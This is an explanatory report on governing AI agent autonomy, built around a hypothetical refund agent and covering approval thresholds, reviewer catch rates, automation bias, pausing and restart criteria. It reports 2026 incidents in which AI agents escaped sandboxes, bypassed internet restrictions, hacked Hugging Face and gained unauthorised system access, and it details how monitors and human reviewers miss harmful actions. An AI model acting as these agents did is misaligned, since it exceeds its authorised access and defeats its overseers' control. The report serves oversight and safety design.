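The rule screens out bad robots fairly well, but a robot with twice the permitted rate has a 41% chance of passing, and one that exactly meets the standard has a 26% chance of failing. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention, or 1,900 hours with one. At eight hours a day, 1,900 hours takes nearly eight months, while the rule's 400 hours take 50 days.

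Eide and Holt call their numbers informed proposals and expect to revise them as evidence arrives. They also require the robot to follow its fallback steps correctly at least 98% of the time, and they exclude robots with an unresolved injury or near miss. Their company, Wybe Labs, designed two of the three parts of ARC, which is another reason to want independent tests. Until those are done, an operator could reasonably use 400 hours as a first screen if it watched promoted robots closely and did not claim to have proved a rate of 0.25.

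### Why promotion and demotion need different thresholds

Suppose the retailer audits 600 payments every month and uses its 1.5% tolerance as the only dividing line. It demotes the agent after a month with ten or more errors and promotes it after a month with nine or fewer. An agent with a constant true error rate of 1.5% would produce ten or more errors in about 41% of months by chance, so it would change level in almost half of all months. Each time, the retailer would have to rearrange staff and explain new delays to customers.

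A gap between the two thresholds prevents most of this. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The retailer might demote the agent after 12 errors in 600 audited payments but restore its authority only when the whole 95% interval for its error rate lies below 1.5%. With 3,000 audited payments, that means 31 errors or fewer. The same borderline agent would lose its authority after about one audit in five and then have about a 2% chance of passing each promotion audit. It would usually stay at the lower level, which is reasonable for an agent that has never been shown to meet the tolerance.

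This gap also delays good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass the 3,000-case audit only about 62% of the time, and the audit takes 500 staff hours. The retailer can narrow the gap if delay is costly and the possible harm is small.

Promotion can also require a longer record than demotion. Bara uses the same error threshold for both but requires two bad cycles before demotion and at least three good ones before promotion. Weber and Taneja base changes in autonomy on the correction rate over a period, so that a few poor outputs don't cause repeated switching. They define separate limits for promotion and demotion but don't require a gap between them.

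Serious errors need a separate rule. If the refund agent makes a single $20,000 error, the retailer should restrict the agent immediately instead of waiting for the next audit.

### Demoting the refund agent

Suppose the retailer decides that staff must approve the 4,000 monthly refunds above $100. It could carry out the decision as follows.

1. A manager records the new limit, the reason for it, the date it starts and the person responsible. The record also contains the conditions for promotion, because staff who set them later may be tempted to fit them to the results.
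2. The retailer finds reviewers. If each approval takes three minutes, 4,000 approvals take 200 hours a month. Without enough staff, customers will wait or reviewers will rush.
3. Engineers program the payment server to hold any refund above $100 until a member of staff releases it from an account that the agent can't use. They also update the agent's prompt, but only so that it tells customers about the wait.
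4. Engineers close the ways around the limit. The server adds up all payments on an order, so the agent can't pay $180 as two refunds of $90. They revoke the agent's old tokens and check whether it can issue gift cards or store credit instead.
5. Testers try to break the limit. They request a refund of $101, split a larger one, use a revoked token and send a message claiming that a manager has already approved the payment. The server should hold or reject all of these.
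6. Staff deal with requests already in progress, so that no large refund goes out under the old rule or gets lost between the two.
7. The system stores each of the agent's proposals before a reviewer can alter it. Otherwise the retailer would measure the combined work of the agent and its reviewers, and could not tell how the agent would perform alone.

Even if reviewers caught every error in the larger refunds, the retailer would still exceed its tolerance of 300 wrong payments a month. If the agent's error rate is 2% for refunds of every size, the 16,000 smaller refunds will include about 320 wrong payments a month. The demotion mainly limits the cost of each error. To reduce the number of errors, engineers still need to make the two repairs, which they should finish while the limit is in force.

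### Giving the authority back

Before restoring the agent's autonomy, the retailer needs evidence about how well it handles the refunds it would again pay on its own. Each month, staff could draw 600 of the 4,000 large refunds at random and check the agent's original proposals in full. After five months, they would have 3,000 cases. If engineers change the agent in the meantime, staff should usually restart the count.

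Suppose the agent passes with 25 errors, none of them serious. By the rule of three, its serious-error rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean four serious errors a month among 4,000 large refunds, at a total cost of $80,000. The retailer would therefore be wise to raise the approval limit to $250 first, and to keep the server's limit on total daily payments after that.

The system may also face harder cases once supervision ends. Fraudsters who know that a person checks large claims may keep their claims small, then try larger ones when the checks stop. Staff should audit more of the newly released refunds in the first weeks and be able to restore the $100 limit the same day if the errors return.

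## Does human approval make the system safer?

The refund agent's demotion relies on clerks to stop its worst payments, and many organisations rely on people in the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that AI agents took through the company's public interface, and estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way. How much harm approval prevents depends on the share of errors that fall in the reviewed cases and on the catch rate, which is the share of those errors that reviewers notice and stop:

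errors remaining = errors × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)

Suppose the refund agent makes two serious errors a month, 90% of them in refunds above $100. If clerks catch 70% of the serious errors they see, 0.74 remain each month (2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7)). If they catch only 30%, 1.46 remain. Even if they caught every error they saw, 0.2 would remain in the smaller refunds, which nobody reviews.

Approval does much less to reduce ordinary errors, because most of them are in smaller refunds. Only about 80 of the agent's 400 wrong payments a month are above $100, so catching 70% of those would still leave about 344 wrong payments.

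### How many errors people catch

Researchers usually measure a catch rate by planting errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks users to approve its commands. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a defect that the automatic tests missed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some deliberately wrong ones. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) instead tracked the real errors that AI agents made while working with a person on three experiments.

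| Study | What people had to notice | Share they caught | Serious refund errors left per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | 13.6% | 1.8 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | 39% | 1.3 |
| *EduPanel* | A wrong rating | 44% | 1.2 |
| *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* | An agent's error during an experiment | 12%, 12% and 26% | 1.5 to 1.8 |

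The X-ray figures probably understate what the person could have caught, because other agents found some of the errors first. None of the studies concerns refunds, and a clerk comparing a claim with an order record may have an easier job. Still, the retailer would be optimistic to assume 70% before measuring it.

Catch rates also vary with the error and the reviewer. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. In the coding study, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although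 some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect.

Reviewers also reject correct work. The experts disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. Each month, clerks who performed like the experts would stop about 35 of the 80 wrong payments above $100 and hold up about 390 valid ones.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference from the better of the two was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides a difference in average performance by the usual spread of results. Combinations did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

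Most of those experiments predated generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for newer studies and extracted the results from 420 papers. Again, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory.

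*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, 16 percentage points below GPT-4 alone, which scored 92%. Doctors without access scored 74%.

This is only indirect evidence about approval, because a doctor using AI can replace a right answer with a wrong one, while a clerk who can only release or hold a payment can't create a wrong payment. The clerk can still refuse a valid claim, and will do so more often if the agent is the better judge of large refunds, so the retailer needs to know how accurate its clerks are without the agent.

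### Automation bias and loss of practice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (missing a problem the system did not flag). For example, a clerk might accept the agent's mistaken claim that a return was on time, which is an error of commission, or never look for an earlier refund because the agent didn't mention one, which is an error of omission.

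Sánchez describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions. They were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% to 46% of the time when it was wrong, depending on their experience. Training doesn't reliably prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who could consult a version without them.

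The effect was smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (7%) and corrected a mistake with the AI's help 29 times. The 560 assessments include those where the advice was right, so the 7% understates how often wrong advice misled the experts. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

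*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with little stake in the task, while the four that found none all used experts on work like their own. So clerks who know the returns policy may resist bad advice better than most experimental subjects. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise alone does not prevent the bias.

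Reviewers may also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails.

Evidence from colonoscopy on whether doctors lose skill after using AI is mixed. Sánchez cites a Polish study of examinations done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors over 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found sizeable polyps in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could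 easily explain. With so few doctors, the study could not rule out a fall to about 23%.

In both studies, the doctors still did the whole examination themselves, so they got more practice than a clerk who only approves refunds. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their skills, but did not test either measure. The retailer could do both by having each clerk regularly decide some claims from scratch.

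### What an approval rate can show

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Testers in its experiment blocked about 17% of planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

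Like an override rate, the 97% approval rate does not prove inattention on its own, because most of the requests were probably harmless. An approval rate is more informative when compared with an audited error rate. If the refund agent is wrong in 2% of cases, about 20 of every 1,000 proposals will be wrong, so a clerk who approved 1,000 in a row almost certainly approved some wrong payments.

It is also useful to compare rejection rates for different kinds of request. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. People may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, but they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

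Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. The company concluded that these users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but users interrupt only when they notice something, and the data don't measure how many harmful actions they missed. Stepping in would also be too late to stop a refund that is sent immediately.

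### When the queue outgrows the staff

The number of reviewers the retailer needs for 4,000 approvals a month depends on how thoroughly they check. If one person has 140 hours a month for this work:

| Minutes per approval | Hours per month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 333 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 667 | 4.8 |

The earlier figure of ten minutes for a full audit check is an assumption. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants took about four minutes to judge one answer from a web-browsing agent, with a suggested limit of five minutes.

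Suppose the retailer assigns two reviewers and each approval takes five minutes. They can finish 3,360 of the 4,000 claims that arrive each month, so the queue grows by 640 a month. After three months, 1,920 customers are waiting and a new claim takes about 17 days to reach a reviewer. To keep up, the reviewers would have to spend no more than 4.2 minutes on each claim. If returns after Christmas raised the monthly number to 6,000, they would have 2.8 minutes.

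Waits become long even before the work exceeds the staff's capacity, because claims arrive unevenly. For one reviewer, with claims arriving at random and checks of varying length, a standard queueing formula gives:

average wait = average checking time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With three-minute checks, the average wait is 12 minutes when u is 80% and 57 minutes when u is 95%.

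Bara argues, without data, that teams plan around how fast AI produces work and then lose the time they saved to a backlog of checking. A manager facing such a backlog may tell reviewers to hurry or let the server release any payment that has waited too long. If hurrying cuts the catch rate from 70% to 30%, the number of serious errors that get through more than doubles. Automatic release lets the agent make payments without approval again, even though nobody has decided to restore that authority. It would be safer to keep payments on hold until a manager adds staff or formally changes the approval limit.

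### Reviewing only risky cases

Reviewing fewer cases can prevent more errors if the retailer chooses them well. Suppose it can identify 1,000 refunds that contain 70% of the serious errors, and clerks with time to check them properly catch 70% of those errors. That leaves 1.02 serious errors a month, compared with 1.46 if rushed clerks review all 4,000 large refunds and catch 30% of the serious errors in them.

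The best evidence for matching the amount of human review to risk comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, AI scored the risk in each mammogram, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The comparison group had the usual two readers. According to Sánchez, the AI-supported group had 44% less reading work, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that low-risk cases need no review.

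Accuracy alone doesn't show how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's.

People who review only flagged cases will miss every error in the unflagged ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in US food-assistance payments. When people reviewed only cases flagged by AI and corrected every real error among them, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When they also did ordinary reviews of other cases, 24 met it, even though reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged by AI. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they support also checking a random sample of unflagged refunds.

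### Planting known errors

The retailer can measure its own catch rate by adding invented wrong claims to the clerks' queue. The payment server must block these claims even if a clerk approves them. If clerks catch 14 of 20, the measured rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to 60% to 78%.

The planted claims should resemble real errors and include some that are hard to spot, since the size of an error made a large difference in *EduPanel*. The retailer should also spread them over several months, because adding 100 to one month's 4,000 claims would more than double the number of errors clerks see and might make them unusually alert.

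Telling clerks what they missed may improve their performance. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

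Human approval also fails when the reviewer notices an error but doesn't act on it. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a wrong rating but rarely changed their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a refund should therefore take no more clicks than approving it.

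### Showing evidence before the recommendation

A clerk who sees only "approve $180, item returned on time" has little to check. The approval screen could instead show the order date, courier record and earlier refunds, and reveal the agent's recommendation only after the clerk has decided. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI. It also found that explanations help when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, but can otherwise increase over-reliance.

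Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the supporting evidence. Twelve people each judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one. With the new display, they found errors in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the display's green ticks contributed, because it ticked requirements based on the agent's own assessment.

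Evidence helps only if the reviewer consults it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts with planted errors and limited how many lines of the original accounts it could look up. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment did not test people, but a clerk who never opens the courier record also can't discover that it contradicts the claim.

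### Using automated checks

Automated checks don't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment a separate AI model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the model missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. More careful reviewers would probably have caught more of the commands the model missed.

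The check also did somewhat worse on real incidents. It missed 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which Claude Code had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised (95% Wilson interval about 9% to 30%). It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that engineers examined, the check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

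An automated check can also direct a reviewer's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors, who could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which had a serious error planted in its advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of the advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

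A second model could compare each customer's refund claim with the courier's record and flag any conflicts. The retailer could test this model with the same planted claims it gives its clerks, and look closely at any that both the model and the clerks miss.

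## When should a system be paused, and what must be shown before restart?

Clerks who approve the agent's refunds will miss some serious errors, so requiring their approval may not contain a costly fault that could recur at any moment. Suppose the retailer finds two $20,000 refunds in one week, paid to customers with similar stories about a missing parcel. This could be a coincidence, or fraudsters may have found a trick that works every time. The retailer knows too little to repair or retire the agent, but it can pause it while staff investigate.

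### Why a pause needs less evidence than retirement

Mistakenly pausing a system does less harm than mistakenly retiring it, because the organisation runs the fallback for only a few days or weeks instead of losing everything the system would have gone on to save. Pausing also stops the losses while the organisation investigates and gathers better evidence for its next decision.

If staff took five minutes over each of the 20,000 monthly requests and cost $30 an hour, a pause would cost about $50,000 a month, or $12,000 a week. If the fraud is real and continues at the same rate, it will cost $40,000 a week. Pausing is worthwhile if p, the probability that the fraud is real, is high enough:

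p > weekly cost of the pause ÷ weekly harm it prevents = 12,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.3

The retailer should therefore pause the agent even if staff think coincidence is somewhat more likely than fraud. To justify retiring it, they would also have to show that no affordable repair or restriction would stop the fraud.

This calculation leaves out the effect of a pause on customers. Handling every request by hand would take about 12 full-time staff, and the retailer is unlikely to have that many free. Thousands of people would wait, and being able to switch the agent back on later doesn't help someone who needed the money for rent. The fallback also makes mistakes, so a pause prevents only the harm the agent would have caused beyond what the fallback causes.

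The case for a pause also weakens with time. Staff may learn a great deal in the first week by tracing both payments, but by the tenth week they may be learning nothing new while the pause is as much of a burden as ever.

Exempting the people who would suffer most can reduce the harm from restricting a system. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company limits how often customers can use a model that attackers are misusing. It exempts emergency services and other safety-critical customers that it has approved in advance, and helps those it hasn't approved find another system.

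### One function, one group of users or the whole system

The retailer could pause one function by sending all missing-parcel claims to staff. It could pause the agent for one group by sending staff every request from accounts less than a month old. Narrow pauses harm fewer people, but they work only if the organisation knows where the fault is. If the same trick also works for damaged-goods claims, pausing missing-parcel claims won't stop it.

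In January 2025, Apple suspended AI-written summaries of notifications from news and entertainment apps after one summary gave a false headline under the BBC's name. Summaries for other apps continued. Apple had an unusually easy fallback, because readers could see the publishers' own headlines instead.

Pausing a system for one group requires a reliable way to tell who is in that group. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

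A pause can continue for some users after it ends for others, as happened with Mythos 5. By June 30, some US organisations had regained access with the government's approval, while Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to other partners, including those abroad.

The US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended because of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow weakness should not be enough to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. If that finding is correct, the suspension prevented little harm, because attackers could have used those models instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the finding, but the comparison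 is the right one to make, because a pause prevents only harm that people couldn't easily do by other means.

Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers had a weaker fallback. Customers also had some idea of what would end the suspension. InfoQ (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that the government would then lift the order.

### Stopping an agent in mid-task

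An agent may be halfway through a job when someone stops it. If the refund agent has paid a customer but not yet updated the order, a clerk who takes over could pay the same customer again. A safe stop therefore involves more than switching off the model:

1. **Stop new work.** The server stops passing requests to the agent but keeps accepting them from customers, so that nobody loses their place in the queue. Engineers also turn off any automatic deletion of logs.
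2. **Finish or reverse open transactions.** Staff deal with each unfinished refund according to how far it has got, as the table below shows.
3. **Suspend credentials.** Engineers disable the agent's passwords and access tokens, and stop any scheduled jobs or scripts it has started. They shouldn't delete the credentials' records, which investigators may need.
4. **Start the fallback.** Staff take over the queue, beginning with urgent cases, and the retailer publishes a realistic waiting time.
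5. **Preserve the evidence.** Engineers copy the logs, prompt, documents, settings and model version before anyone repairs anything.
6. **Tell those affected.** The retailer informs customers with open claims, the staff who answer their calls, and the companies that supply the model and process the payments.

| Where the refund has got to | What staff do |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't decided | Move the request to the staff queue |
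| The agent has approved it but not sent the money | Cancel the payment and decide the claim afresh |
| The agent has sent the payment but received no confirmation | Ask the payment company whether it went through before anyone pays again |
| The customer has the money but the order still shows no refund | Update the order, then check whether the refund was right |

The order of these steps depends on the suspected fault. If an agent is merely slow or inaccurate, it may be safest to let it finish the transactions it has started. If someone may have taken control of it, engineers should suspend its credentials immediately and leave the unfinished work to staff.

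An automatic stop can fail. On September 20, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

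OpenAI had already published a sensible rule for such cases that August. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff should pause an activity if they couldn't conclusively dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If the September alert fell under this rule, the run continued for about two hours too long. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

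The refund agent handles about 28 requests an hour if it works around the clock. A delay of two and a half hours in stopping it would let through about 70 more requests, while a delay of 35 seconds would probably let through none. The retailer can find out how long a stop would take by rehearsing it on a test copy of the agent, including at night, when the people who know the system are asleep.

### What replay and testing can prove

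A paused system produces no new results from live use, so the evidence for restarting it has to come from replays and tests. OpenAI used both in 2026 after pausing a model that some employees were using for long, independent tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model had got around its restrictions in ways that the company's earlier tests hadn't covered.

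OpenAI built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that could pause a session. It then reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

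The severity judgement seems too lenient in at least one case. The model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. Reviewers should consider the potential damage from such failures as well as the actual damage.

OpenAI also acknowledged that a rerun may not reproduce the original behaviour, because models vary randomly and engineers can't perfectly rebuild the original conditions. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that the agent has been repaired. An unrepaired agent that fails a case with probability f will pass all n independent reruns with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula as for the chance of a clean audit.

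Suppose the unrepaired refund agent wrongly pays one of the missing-parcel claims in 30% of reruns. Ten clean reruns after the repair would be strong evidence that the repair helped, because the unrepaired agent would pass all ten less than 3% of the time. If the unrepaired agent wrongly paid the claim in only 5% of reruns, it would pass all ten about 60% of the time, and staff would need 59 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5%. Staff should therefore measure the failure rate before the repair to know how many clean reruns to require.

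Replaying a recording avoids this randomness, but it tests only the monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the activity from a July incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The new monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded these monitors after the incident, so they should be expected to catch it.

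Testers can look for failures that haven't happened yet by deliberately attacking the system. Before ending its September pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings, and OpenAI then fixed these problems. Exame adds that researchers had given the agents code and hints. This help made the test more demanding, as a restart test should be.

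A system can pass all these tests and still have the underlying fault. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for taking its internal model offline, but argued that a model prone to evading its restrictions will find new ways to do so after each repair. Similarly, if the refund agent treats whatever customers paste into their messages as true, blocking one false story will leave many others that work.

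### Restart criteria

The organisation should write the restart criteria when it pauses the system, before anyone knows which will be hard to meet. Suppose the investigation finds that fraudsters pasted fake courier notices into their messages and the agent trusted the notices instead of checking the courier's records.

| Criterion | What the retailer should require | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
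| Cause found | The agent refuses both claims when engineers remove the fake notice and change nothing else | The agent's own explanation of why it paid |
| Repair tested on the failing cases | Enough clean reruns of both claims, and of new versions that testers invent | One clean run of each |
| Safeguards shown to work | The payment server rejects a test refund of $20,000, and staff can stop the agent within a minute | A document listing the controls |
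| Independent sign-off | Someone who didn't build the agent examines the evidence and has the power to refuse | Approval by the engineers who made the repair |
| Staged return | The agent first drafts decisions, then pays refunds up to $100, with results set in advance that would stop each stage | Full authority on the first day |
| Decision date | A named person must decide by a certain date | A pause "until further notice" |

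If nobody finds the cause, the retailer may still be able to restart part of the system. It could let the agent handle ordinary returns while staff keep handling missing-parcel claims, provided tests give good reason to think the fault affects only those claims.

Fable 5's return met several of these criteria. Anthropic knew which technique had got around the safeguards and trained a new automated filter, called a classifier, that blocked it in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, first on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow.

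The repair, a new classifier, also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model and tells the user, so people still get an answer. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and we can infer little from it about techniques that nobody has reported.

Independent sign-off is worth less if the reviewer never checks the repair. In a separate review, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. The retailer's reviewer should at least rerun a few failing claims personally.

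On the decision date, the named person should have to choose whether to restart the agent, replace it, retire it, or extend the pause with a new reason and a new date. An automatic restart would be dangerous because the agent could go back into use even if engineers hadn't found the fault. If retirement were automatic, the retailer could lose a useful agent merely because an investigation ran a week late.

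### The 2026 training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic also announced pauses in 2026 that halted the training and testing of their most advanced models. The pauses did not cover production systems, and customers appear to have kept access to the companies' products throughout.

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face incident in July. The company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities added to the urgency.

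During those two weeks, OpenAI strengthened and attacked its research environments and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On August 18, when OpenAI described the pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs first and gave no restart date. It described stopping only research and training work, so customers probably kept their access to its products.

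Anthropic paused some of its testing and training in August 2026, after it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests and the UK AI Security Institute had reported another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says that the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. During the pauses, it introduced real-time monitoring and moved its high-risk internal security tests to stronger sandboxes.

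Anthropic restarted most of the training after installing a classifier to detect attempts to escape. Some high-risk environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) stayed paused until staff could review them by hand or install an updated classifier. The pause covered only unreleased models, so Anthropic had no reason to interrupt the models its customers were using.

In April, Anthropic had tried a different kind of stop, freezing changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and required each repaired one to pass a new review before returning to use. But a restart rule depends on the people who apply it, and the company later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

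OpenAI paused a second time because of the internet incident of September 20, according to its own report. An Associated Press report carried by Arab News instead linked the pause to separate incidents on government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. The company stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for other gaps. It abandoned training of the model involved.

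Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, without live internet access. OpenAI said it was also resuming "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, and Exame reported that the changes affected research environments separate from those customers use. Both details suggest that deployed products kept running, although neither confirms it.

The September pause had the clearest restart condition, and OpenAI published evidence from its tests. But in all three training pauses, the company that stopped the work also decided when it was safe to resume. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

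OpenAI has since moved somewhat towards fixed rules. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, says a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

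## When should a system be replaced?

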